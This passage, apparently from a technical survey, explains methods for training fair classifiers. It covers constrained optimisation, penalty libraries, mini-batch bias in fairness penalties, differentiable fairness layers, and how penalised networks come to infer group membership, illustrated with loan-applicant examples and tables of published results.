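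Using the true decisions to set the penalty weights removed most of the disparity without reducing accuracy. The three-model mixture met all four limits on the training data but narrowly missed two of them on the test data. When both players used the surrogate, the models met every limit by more than necessary, and their error rose. Cotter and colleagues attribute this to overly strict hinge surrogates.

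The hinge constraints may have been impossible to satisfy. If they used the same hinges as the paired bounds on the parity gap, the surrogate violations for women and men, weighted by their numbers among high earners, would average at least 0.9 for any model. Multipliers based on the surrogate would then keep rising however fair the decisions became. The theorem would also not apply to this experiment, so the two-player method's good result would be purely empirical.

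### Decisions by lot

With a random mixture, two applicants with identical files can receive different decisions. If the first model in the example approves them and the second rejects them, each has a one-in-three chance of a loan. A lender would struggle to explain such a rejection, and a rejected applicant could reapply until the first model was drawn.

One reply is that identical applicants still have identical chances, and that the draw affects only people on whom the models disagree. If the models agree on 95% of applicants, those decisions don't depend on chance. The lender can also prevent repeated draws by fixing each applicant's draw, for example by deriving it from an identity number, although two otherwise identical applicants could still get different results.

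Another reply is that randomising allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single available model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) randomise for this reason in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, but accept that a fixed model is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or slightly exceeds the limit.

Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that real applications often rule out random decisions. They suggest turning the mixture into one fixed model by weighted averaging or voting, which is easier with only a few models. However, this conversion can make the result unfair again. With voting, the second model in the example always wins because it has 2/3 of the votes, so the gap is −0.05 instead of 0. The designer would have to measure the gap again after the conversion.

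### The reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues also use prices, but they leave the model step to any learning program that accepts weighted examples. Their constraint for demographic parity compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. If group a makes up a share pₐ of the data and has price λₐ, approving one of its members costs an extra:

λₐ/pₐ − (sum of all groups' prices)

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, with prices of 0.1 and 0. Each approval in A then costs an extra 0.1 and each approval in B costs 0.1 less. An ordinary mistake costs 1:

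| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrower in A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bad borrower in A | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Good borrower in B | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Bad borrower in B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. If the extra cost in A exceeded 1, rejecting a good borrower there would have a lower cost than approving them, so the learner would treat that person as a bad borrower.

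In each round, the learner trains a new classifier on the weighted data, and the algorithm measures the classifier's true violations and updates the penalties for them. It stops when neither player could improve on its average play by more than a chosen amount ν, and returns a random mixture of all the classifiers.

The learner usually still needs a surrogate, even though the fairness constraints do not. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead.

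The guarantee can also require many rounds of training. If B is the cap on the sum of the constraint multipliers, the mixture may exceed the fairness limit by (1 + 2ν)/B, plus sampling error. With two groups, the algorithm needs at most 16B² × ln(5)/ν² rounds. Setting B = 100 and ν = 0.01 to reduce the excess to about 0.01 could therefore take 2.6 billion rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. This is a worst case, and the stopping rule can end training much earlier.

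Users can easily misread the limit ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, points out that two groups' rates may differ by up to 2ε, because each may differ from the overall rate by up to ε.

For designers who want one fixed model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training a classifier at each of many settings of the fairness penalty weights and choosing among them by actual error and fairness gap, much as SearchFair does. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over only one number. With four groups, it requires a search over three numbers, and equalised odds requires six, which they consider too much computation.

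They tested the mixtures on Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918), Law School (20,649) and Dutch census data (60,420), using logistic regression and decision trees. They held out a quarter of each dataset for testing and varied the disparity limit from 0.001 to 0.1. On the test data, the mixtures matched or beat three simpler methods, within statistical uncertainty. Nearly every method reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data. One of the simpler methods, which adjusts a finished model's outputs separately for each group, left no statistically detectable disparity but sometimes made more errors. It also requires each applicant's group at decision time. The fixed models from the search over penalty weights sometimes did not reach the lowest disparities in training, but they performed almost as well as the mixtures on the test data.

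### Meeting the limit on new data

The models described so far can still exceed their limits among new applicants because of sampling error. Of the methods compared here, only the calibrated constraints of Xue and colleagues met their limits on new data about as often as the user specified.

Xue and colleagues require the constraint to hold not only for the training data but also for every slightly reweighted version of them. In large samples, this is almost the same as adding a safety margin:

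average violation + z × σ/√n ≤ 0

Here σ is the standard deviation of one person's contribution to the violation, n is the sample size, and z is 1.645 for a 95% probability. With 10,000 people in two equal groups and approval rates of 20%, the margin is about 0.015, so training must bring the measured gap down to about 0.035 to keep the true gap below 0.05. Standard mini-batch algorithms can handle reweighting, whereas an explicit margin generally makes a convex constraint non-convex.

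As in the two-player method, the model step uses a surrogate, while the true decisions set the penalty weight. The proof assumes smooth constraints and a unique best solution, so it does not strictly cover constraints that count decisions. If several constraints bind at once, the probability of meeting all of them is lower. For example, two independent constraints that each hold with a probability of 95% hold together about 90% of the time.

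In tests on the Adult dataset, Xue and colleagues treated the full dataset as the population and drew 100 training sets half its size. Models trained with ordinary constraints met parity limits of 0.01 to 0.05 in about half of the runs, as the researchers' theorem predicts. Models trained with calibrated constraints met the limits about as often as intended, at target rates of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. Reaching 95% raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points.

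They also tested an earlier proposal by Cotter and others to split the training data, using one part to adjust the model and the other to set the penalties for violating the fairness constraints. The split improved the success rate only slightly on Adult, and the error rate varied more between runs because the model learned from less data. *FIFA* (2022) instead changes the loss inside the learner, combines this with the reductions approach, and reports that both accuracy and fairness carry over better to new data.

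### Constrained training of neural networks

Constrained methods for neural networks have much weaker theoretical support. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no algorithm with guarantees for the general problem, in which the loss and constraints are non-convex, have corners and come from mini-batches. They compared four practical algorithms:

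- The augmented Lagrangian method combines prices with a penalty on the squared violation.
- A smoothed version of it also keeps the parameters close to a running average.
- Stochastic Ghost chooses each step by solving a small problem with straight-line approximations.
- The switching method lowers the loss while the constraint is nearly met, and otherwise lowers the violation.

In the first test, networks predicted whether 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, not the difference in their rates of favourable predictions. The table shows averages over ten runs. Kliachkin and colleagues report a fairness measure that equals half the parity gap when there are two groups, so the table doubles their figures.

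| Training | Parity gap, training data | Parity gap, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.19 | 0.20 | 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 0.18 | 0.18 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.12 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.15 | 0.17 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.16 | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| Switching method | 0.19 | 0.21 | 21.2% |

The switching method stayed closest to its limit on the difference in losses, yet its parity gap was no smaller than without a constraint. Equal losses do not imply equal rates of positive predictions. In these data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people had high incomes, so a perfect model would have no loss in either group but a parity gap of 0.10.

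Both augmented Lagrangian methods met the loss limit on the training data, but the difference in losses shifted slightly on the test data. A second experiment, on people in Virginia, limited how far the average loss in each of five marital-status groups could be from the mean across groups. A model trained with a penalty met all five limits in training but exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Kliachkin and colleagues report that the three constrained methods in this experiment stayed within the limits. They also found the penalty's weight harder to tune than the settings of the constrained methods.

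### Avoiding fairness that helps nobody

A model can meet a fairness limit by treating one group worse without helping the other. If two groups have average losses of 0.30 and 0.40, raising both to 0.42 closes the gap but leaves both groups worse off on average. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) showed that fairness penalties can produce inefficient models on three samples of US employment data.

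The BADR method minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, which gives a Pareto-efficient model for suitable losses. It then adjusts the groups' weights to improve a fairness measure of the designer's choice. The problem is "bilevel" because each choice of weights requires solving a training problem. To avoid retraining from scratch each time, BADR updates the model and the weights together, along with an estimate of how the weights affect fairness.

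Tanji and colleagues prove that the weights approach a point where small changes no longer improve fairness, which may be only a local optimum. The proof requires strongly convex losses and a smooth fairness measure, so the parity gap would again need a surrogate. In experiments on eleven datasets and seven fairness measures, they report that their method did better on the chosen measure than other Pareto-efficient methods, without lower test accuracy.

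BADR does not enforce a limit on the fairness gap, so the fairest Pareto-efficient model may still have a larger gap than the designer would accept. Narrowing it further would then require a model that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that at least one group's loss could be reduced without raising any other group's.

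## Fairness penalties and layers for neural networks: small batches and shifting denominators

Neural networks usually learn from mini-batches, small random samples that are each used for one training step. A fairness score computed from a few dozen people is noisy, and for some scores the noise does not average out over many steps. Criteria that cover only the people a model approves, or only those it rejects, pose another difficulty, because training changes which people they cover.

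### Fairness criteria as ratios

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, present a software library of fairness penalties that a designer can add to the loss of a neural network. The library covers any criterion that requires every group to have the same value of a ratio of this form:

Σ(α₀ + β₀dᵢ) / Σ(α₁ + β₁dᵢ), summed over the group's members

Here dᵢ is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. The α and β terms may depend on a person's features and true outcome yᵢ, but not on their group or on the model. The numerator and denominator are both linear in the decisions, so Buyl and colleagues call the ratio a linear-fractional statistic. For the bank's eight loan applicants, five such criteria give these values:

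| Criterion | Ratio that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approved / everyone | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Equal opportunity | approved good borrowers / good borrowers | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Accuracy equality | correct decisions / everyone | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Predictive parity | approved good borrowers / approved | 2/3 | 1/1 |
| Treatment equality | rejected good borrowers / approved bad borrowers | 0/1 | 0/0 |

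The model affects the denominator only for predictive parity and treatment equality. For the other three criteria, setting a group's ratio equal to a given number is already a linear condition on the decisions, and so is setting it equal to the overall ratio. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved people who repay, and the overall precision changes with the decisions too. Buyl and colleagues therefore fix a target value c and multiply out the fraction:

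Σ[(α₀ − cα₁) + (β₀ − cβ₁)dᵢ] = 0

For precision, this reduces to Σdᵢ(yᵢ − c) = 0. Three of the bank's four approved applicants would repay, so c is 3/4. Each approved good borrower adds 1/4 to the sum, and each approved bad borrower subtracts 3/4. The sum is −1/4 in group A and 1/4 in group B, but both must be zero.

Fixing the target rules out some fair models. A bank with a precision of 0.8 in both groups would satisfy predictive parity but fail the condition for c = 3/4. Buyl and colleagues reduce this problem by setting c to the current model's overall value and updating it during training, although they have no proof that this procedure converges. Multiplying out also creates a false solution. If the bank rejected everyone in group B, the sum for that group would be zero, even though precision is undefined for a group without approvals.

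The library replaces each decision with the network's predicted probability so that it can compute gradients. The ratios are then exact only if the lender approves people at random with those probabilities. Buyl and colleagues warn that real decisions may still depend on a cut-off, in which case the probabilities are just another surrogate.

The library also accepts continuous attributes such as age by weighting each person in the sums by their age. This method detects only linear trends. If a lender approves 20% of people aged 20, 80% of those aged 50 and 20% of those aged 80, and the three ages are equally common, the age-weighted approval rate equals the overall rate of 40%. The lender would pass despite strongly favouring the middle-aged.

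### Penalising the violation or the distance to a fair model

A violation penalty starts from each group's relative deviation from the overall ratio:

vₖ = |group k's ratio / overall ratio − 1|

For demographic parity, both of the bank's groups have a deviation of 0.5. Dividing by the overall ratio prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by giving everyone a smaller probability. One version of the penalty combines the deviations with a norm, such as the square root of their summed squares. Another, SmoothMax, is meant to approximate the largest deviation among K groups:

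log(Σ exp(vₖ)) − log K

For small deviations, however, SmoothMax is much closer to the average than to the maximum. Suppose one of ten equal groups has an approval rate of 25% and the other nine have 52.8%. The largest deviation is 0.5 and the average is 0.10, but SmoothMax is 0.11. A designer who wants to protect the worst-treated group should not read this score as that group's deviation.

For demographic parity, a violation penalty pushes every probability in a group equally hard, while a projection penalty can push some harder than others. The projection penalty finds the fair set of probabilities closest to the network's own, then penalises the distance between the two sets. Because the target c is fixed, finding the closest fair set is a convex problem, and Buyl and colleagues found that ten steps of a standard solver were enough.

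They measure distance in three ways, one of which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ. With KL divergence, the penalty's slope with respect to the network's output for a person, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, is the network's probability minus the fair one. The ordinary logistic loss would have the same slope if the fair probability replaced the person's true outcome, so the penalty in effect gives the network a second, fairer label for each person.

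Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on data about bank marketing, credit cards, law school admissions and income, with two to four sensitive attributes at once. They measured the largest relative deviation and the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, SmoothMax and the KL projection both greatly reduced the deviations with little loss of AUC, and the projection did better than SmoothMax. Both also outperformed three existing penalties, including in a separate comparison with only one sensitive attribute, the most those penalties can handle.

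All the methods struggled with predictive parity and treatment equality. SmoothMax never made the deviations worse, but the KL projection usually worsened both fairness and AUC on the test data. SmoothMax reduced the deviations much more consistently on the training data, so overfitting explains part of the difficulty. The condition was still hard for a network to learn after it had been made linear in the probabilities. Buyl and colleagues also calculated the deviations from probabilities, so even the good results do not show that thresholded decisions were equally fair.

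### When training changes who counts

Some criteria concern only rejected people. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, compare how much rejected men and women would have to change to get a mortgage. If one applicant needs $200 more income and another needs $400 more, the second faces a larger burden even though the lender rejected both. Effort is the smallest change that would lead to approval, weighted by how hard each feature is to change. For logistic regression with a threshold of 0, it is:

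eᵢ = max(0, −f(xᵢ)) / s

Here s measures how much the output rises per unit of effort. Effort parity requires the average of eᵢ among rejected people to be the same in both groups. Since the set of rejected people changes abruptly whenever somebody crosses the threshold, Fang and colleagues give everyone a soft rejection weight:

ωᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(κ(hᵢ − 0.5)))

Here hᵢ is the predicted probability of repayment, and κ, set to 10, controls the steepness. Each group's average effort becomes Σωᵢeᵢ / Σωᵢ, a ratio of sums like the one in the search for badly treated groups. The training penalty is the absolute difference between the two averages.

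Approved people need no effort but still have some weight in the denominator, so they lower the average. Suppose every rejected person in two groups has a repayment probability of 0.3 and an effort of 1, and every approved person has a probability of 0.8. Each rejected person then has a weight of 0.88, and each approved person 0.05. If the lender rejects 10 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in the other, the soft averages are 0.67 and 0.95. The penalty therefore includes a gap of 0.28, even though rejected people in both groups face the same effort. A larger κ would shrink this error but would also flatten the slope for people far from the approval threshold.

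A lender can also lower a group's average effort without making approval easier for anyone. If two rejected women have efforts of 1 and 3, their average is 2. Rejecting a third woman who is only 0.1 below the threshold lowers the average to 1.37. Fang and colleagues suggest that a tighter standard for marginal applicants may explain why lending losses and interest revenue fell in one of their experiments. An auditor should therefore check approval rates alongside average effort.

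The model was a logistic regression trained on 9,195 mortgages issued in 2018. Lenders had approved all of these loans, so the "rejected" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. At its highest weight, a penalty on effort reduced the gap by about 60%, with modest changes in predictive performance. A second version of effort counts only the changes that applicants make themselves and lets other features adjust as a consequence. If a higher income lowers someone's debt ratio, only the income increase counts as effort. Penalising this version reduced the gap by more than 90%, but AUC fell and expected losses rose.

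Closing the gap between the groups' averages did not make their distributions of effort alike. At the smallest weight for the second version, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions was 0.108, compared with 0.126 without a penalty. Both figures varied a lot between the five runs.

### Denominators close to zero

When few people count towards a ratio, each of them has a large influence on it. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the approval probabilities in a group, the slope of the group's precision with respect to person i's probability is:

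(yᵢ − precision) / Σhⱼ

In a group of 100 people with an average probability of 0.5, raising one person's probability by 0.01 changes precision by at most 0.0002. If the average probability is 0.01, the same change can shift precision by nearly 0.01, about 50 times as much, so one training step can overshoot badly. Treatment equality is worse because its ratio can grow without limit as the number of approved bad borrowers approaches zero.

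Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the slopes of their effort penalty that holds only if each group has at least one rejected person. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of rejected people, so, other things being equal, it is 100 times as large with 1 rejection as with 100. If a group has no rejections, the soft formula still returns an average effort of zero, which could be mistaken for a real result even though there is nobody to average over.

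Small denominators also make the final measurement unreliable. In the occupation-prediction models described in *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), the measured gender gap among surgeons sometimes changed sign from one small training sample to another. With the smallest samples, the models predicted only 41 surgeons in the test data. The study recommends comparing simple selection rates when data are scarce. A designer who needs precision or effort could set a minimum for each group's denominator and skip the penalty on mini-batches that fall below it.

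### A fair model looks unfair in a small batch

Even with a fixed denominator, a small batch can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a model approves exactly half of each group, and a mini-batch contains 16 people from each. The gap between the two approval rates in the batch has a standard deviation of:

√(0.25/16 + 0.25/16) = 0.177

The gap averages zero across batches because its positive and negative values cancel, but its absolute value averages 0.14. A penalty on the absolute gap would therefore indicate substantial unfairness in a perfectly fair model, however many batches the designer averaged over. Quadrupling the batch size only halves the average absolute gap.

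The signed gap behaves better. Let g be the smooth gap in the full data, meaning the average surrogate value in group A minus the average in group B. If every batch contains a fixed number of randomly chosen people from each group, each group's batch average has an expected value equal to its full-data average. The expected batch gap is therefore g, and its expected slope is the slope of g. The number of people from each group can also vary randomly between batches, as long as neither group is ever missing. But if a group makes up 5% of the data, about 19% of random batches of 32 contain none of its members.

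Squaring the batch gap ĝ breaks this property. If v_A and v_B are the variances of the surrogate values within the groups, and n_A and n_B are the numbers drawn from each, then:

average of ĝ² = g² + v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B

In the example with 16 people per group, the extra terms add up to 0.031, while a true gap of 0.1 contributes 0.01. The extra terms also depend on the model, so training can reduce them by giving everyone in a group similar values, which makes the predictions less informative without making them fairer.

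The absolute value has a similar fault, because its slope depends on the sign of the batch gap. If surrogate values have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group and the true gap is 0.05, the batch gap has the wrong sign in about 32% of batches with 16 people per group. In those batches, the penalty pushes the model to widen the true gap.

Fixing the group sizes does not help with precision, because the denominator still varies between batches. Suppose a group has two members, one who would repay and has a probability of 0.9, and one who would not and has a probability of 0.1. The group's smooth precision is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If each person is in a separate batch, the smooth precision is 1 in the first batch and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5.

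Buyl and colleagues measured the batch error for SmoothMax on 39,133 people. Small batches overstated the penalty, but the average was close to the full-data value with 1,024 people per batch. They used 4,096 to be safe. But they tested an unfair network, where the batch gap rarely has the wrong sign and the error is small. For a fair model that approves half of each group, batches with 512 people from each group would still show an average absolute gap of 0.025 in approval rates.

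The direction of the error depends on the score. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) shows that for one objective used in recommender systems, smaller batches tend to give a value that is too low. In practice, the harm may be modest. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found small, inconsistent effects on fairness. With larger batches, the equalised-odds gap tended to shrink on CelebA's face images but grow on two medical image datasets.

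### Getting unbiased slopes from small batches

The simplest remedies are larger batches and a fixed number of people from each group in each batch. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), balancing the groups within batches reduced unfairness on test data for several training methods. A designer can also avoid the absolute value by putting a Lagrange multiplier on the signed gap, if the multiplier changes only slowly over many batches. For a squared gap, multiplying the gap from one batch by the slope from a second, independent batch gives the correct slope on average, because the two batches' errors are unrelated.

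Lowy and colleagues solve the problem by rewriting the penalty. Their method, FERMI, appears in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021). The squared gap illustrates the idea:

g² = the maximum over w of (2wg − w²)

The maximum occurs at w = g. If g is 0.1, then w = 0.1 gives 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, which is g². For any fixed w, the expression in brackets is linear in g, so an unbiased estimate of the gap from a batch gives unbiased estimates of the expression's value and slope. Training changes the model to lower the objective and changes w to raise it. Over many batches, w settles near the true gap, which no single small batch could estimate well.

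FERMI applies this rewriting to a measure of how strongly predictions depend on group membership. For two groups and yes-or-no predictions, the measure is:

p(1 − p) × G² / (r(1 − r))

Here p is group A's share of the data, G is the gap between the groups and r is the overall rate of favourable predictions, with both G and r calculated from predicted probabilities. With more than two groups or possible predictions, a matrix replaces w. The rewritten objective is a sum of one term per person, so a batch of any size, even one person, gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

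*f-FERM* (2023) extends this approach to a whole family of penalties and warns that biased slopes can stop training from converging even when the problem is strongly convex. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which aims to keep models fair when the population changes, also adds variables to avoid this bias. It warns that naive mini-batch training may even produce unfair models. Unbiased slopes can still be very noisy, and these methods reduce a score calculated from probabilities, not from actual decisions.

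### A layer that makes group averages agree

A penalty only discourages unfair outputs. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to the network that corrects them. The layer takes a batch of raw outputs z and returns the closest outputs u that satisfy a limit on the difference between group averages:

minimise Σ(uᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |ū_A − ū_B| ≤ ε

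With two groups and one limit, the solution is a constant shift for each group. If A's raw average is higher than B's by g, and g exceeds ε, the layer subtracts (g − ε) × n_B/(n_A + n_B) from every output in A and adds (g − ε) × n_A/(n_A + n_B) to every output in B. Suppose a batch contains 4 people from A with an average output of 0.9 and 12 from B with an average of 0.1. For ε = 0, the layer lowers each output in A by 0.6 and raises each output in B by 0.2, so both groups average 0.3.

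This shift has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. The lender therefore has to use each applicant's group when it makes a decision, which may be impossible or forbidden. A person's result also depends on who else is in the batch, so the same application could succeed in one batch and fail in another.

Training through the layer requires the slope of each corrected output with respect to each raw one. Troxell and colleagues compute these slopes by differentiating the equations that the best solution must satisfy, which means solving one linear system per batch. When the limit binds, the layer removes the part of a training step that would change the gap and passes on the rest. For example, if groups A and B are the same size, a step that would raise every output in A by 1 and leave B unchanged becomes a step that raises every output in both groups by 0.5. The layer never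 enlarges a slope, so it cannot cause the instability that comes from slopes growing too large.

The guarantee has the same weakness as the covariance constraint, because equal average outputs do not imply equal rates of favourable decisions. For the eight loan applicants, the layer would change nothing and leave the parity gap at 0.5. The layer is better suited to tasks where the output itself matters, such as predicting wages.

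Troxell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain why they do not constrain thresholded decisions directly. The set of outputs with equal approval rates is not convex, meaning that a point between two of its members can fall outside it. Suppose a batch has one person from each group, so that parity means approving both or rejecting both. The outputs (3, 1) approve both and (−1, −3) reject both, but their average, (1, −1), approves only the first person. The nearest fair outputs can also change abruptly. From (1, −1), rejecting the first person and approving the second require equally large changes, so a tiny difference in the raw outputs decides which correction the layer would make.

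A designer can easily equalise the rates of a finished model by ranking each group's members by output and choosing a separate threshold for each group. It is harder to do this inside the network during training while keeping the gradients useful.

### From batches to streams

If every batch meets the limit, the combined data also meet it when all batches contain the groups in the same proportions, but may not when the proportions differ. Suppose one batch has three people from A and one from B, all with corrected outputs of 1, and another has one from A and three from B, all with corrected outputs of −1. The gap is 0 in each batch, but over both batches A averages 0.5 and B averages −0.5.

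Troxell and colleagues prove that varying proportions can add at most this much to the gap:

Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

Here p is group A's overall share, Δ is the largest deviation from that share in any batch, and R is the largest absolute group average. In the example, the formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 4 = 1, which equals the actual gap.

Small batches cause another problem at decision time. With one person from each group and a limit close to zero, the layer would have to give both people nearly the same output. Troxell and colleagues therefore offer an online version for applications that arrive a few at a time. It keeps a price λ, which starts at 0, and handles each batch of b people as follows:

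1. Choose the outputs that minimise their squared distance from the raw outputs plus λ × b × the batch's absolute gap.
2. Raise λ if the gap exceeds ε and lower it if the gap is smaller, but never below 0. The adjustments shrink over time.

They prove that the average absolute gap per batch, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to ε or below. Any excess over ε shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of batches, so halving the bound on the excess takes 16 times as many batches.

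Averaging absolute gaps is stricter than necessary, for the same reason that a fair model looks unfair in a small batch. If two equal-sized batches with the same group proportions have gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, the average absolute gap is 0.1 but the combined gap is 0. Troxell and colleagues state that the two quantities coincide when proportions are stable, but the average is then only an upper limit on the combined gap. If proportions vary, the combined gap can exceed the average, as the example with outputs of 1 and −1 shows.

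### How the layer performed

The main comparison was with a network trained normally and then corrected by the same projection. On 2,102 small-business loan applications, the limit applied to rural businesses and to new ones. Training with the layer improved AUC by 1.46% on average over 25 random splits. A network with a very heavy fairness penalty made the same prediction for everyone.

Troxell and colleagues also trained five types of image model to detect smiles in CelebA and to predict whether people in the FairFace dataset were over 30. All the methods in this table met the limits on average outputs:

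| Image model | CelebA, layer | CelebA, corrected afterwards | FairFace, layer | FairFace, corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

The layer was more accurate in every case, by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Networks trained with a penalty reached only about 50% accuracy on CelebA and 55% on FairFace. That comparison is weak evidence about penalties in general, because the procedure for choosing their weight prioritised meeting very tight limits over accuracy. With a looser limit, ResNet-18 trained with the penalty reached 70.5% on CelebA. The limits concern average outputs, so the results also don't show how much the rates of smile predictions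 differed between groups.

The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 artificial regression datasets, depending on the batch sizes. With large batches, it did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets that also required predictions to stay within a narrow range. Troxell and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in such restricted spaces and that a later correction may avoid this.

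Small batches at decision time reduced accuracy. On FairFace, which had 14 protected groups, ResNet-18's accuracy was 77% in batches of 256 and no more than 59% in batches of 14. The online version made a difference of at most about 2 percentage points in these tests. Troxell and colleagues credit it with the higher accuracy in the smallest batches, but under the switching rule in their published algorithm, the ordinary projection produced those higher figures.

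## How trained networks meet a parity penalty: inferring group membership

A network trained with a penalty on the parity gap needs group labels during training but not when it makes decisions. Such a network could close the gap by ignoring the features that distinguish the groups, or by using them to infer each person's group and treating the groups differently. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that their image classifiers mostly did the latter.

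### Shifting one group's outputs

Suppose the outputs in both groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. With a threshold of 0, the lender approves 69% of A and 31% of B. It could correct the gap in several ways:

| Correction | Approved in A | Approved in B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| Add 2 to every output | 99% | 93% | 0.06 |
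| Subtract 0.5 in A, add 0.5 in B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The same shifts, with 90% of groups guessed correctly | 53% | 47% | 0.07 |
| Shifts of 0.6, with 90% of groups guessed correctly | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

The last three corrections depend on telling the groups apart. A network can do this without the protected attribute if other features reveal it. The last two rows assume that wrong guesses are unrelated to the original outputs. Larger shifts then make up for the wrong guesses, but they disadvantage people who resemble the other group. In the last row, the lender approves only 14% of the members of B whom the network mistakes for members of A, down from 31% before the correction.

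*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates this effect with 2,000 artificial job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A model trained with the covariance constraint nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired.

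They found the same pattern in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to simulate bias. The features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. In the test data, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women.

The most accurate rule that cannot see the group also relies on guessing it. Approving someone with features x changes the expected parity gap in proportion to P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B, where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. The best rule adjusts that person's cut-off accordingly:

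approve if P(y = 1 | x) > c + λ × (P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B)

Here c is the cut-off without a fairness limit, and λ depends on how strict the limit is. With groups of equal size, c = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, someone with a 90% chance of belonging to A needs a repayment probability of 0.66, while someone with a 10% chance needs 0.34.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) proves a general version for several protected attributes and criteria. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proves a similar result for numerical predictions such as salaries. These theorems describe the best possible rule, which a trained network may not find.

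### Group information in the last layer

ResNet50, a standard image network, converts a photo into 2,048 numbers in its last layer and computes its output as a weighted sum of them. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether these numbers reveal the protected attribute. They chose nine attributes from the CelebA photos, such as smiling, young and male. They paired each attribute, as the prediction target, with each of the other eight, as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs.

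For each pair, they trained 12 networks with penalty weights from 0 to 30. The penalty was the squared difference between the two groups' average sigmoid outputs. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. They left out networks that gave nearly the same prediction for every input.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, heavier penalties tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the target was CelebA's "attractive" label and the protected attribute was sex, the accuracy of predicting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%. Lohaus and colleagues found similar patterns in a smaller network and in the FairFace photos, with race and gender as the protected attributes. The relationship was significant less often when they penalised the absolute gap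 instead of its square.

In the "attractive" example, the network trained without a penalty already revealed sex with about 90% accuracy, so the penalty mainly made existing information easier to extract. A network can also contain information that does not affect its decisions. The last-layer test alone therefore cannot show that the penalised networks treat the groups differently.

### A second head that predicts the group

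To test this, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses group membership openly. It has two heads, which are separate outputs computed from the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the protected attribute, with values close to 0 or 1. After training, they combine the heads:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The coefficient a₁ shifts the outputs of one inferred group relative to the other, and a₂ shifts everyone's outputs. Both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, so their combination is too. The designer can merge them into one head, and the resulting network has the same structure as an ordinary one.

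The table shows how many of eight CelebA tasks each method solved with the required reduction in the parity gap between men and women:

| Method | Needs the true group for each decision | Gap cut by half | Gap cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each group | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Two heads, merged | no | 8 | 8 |
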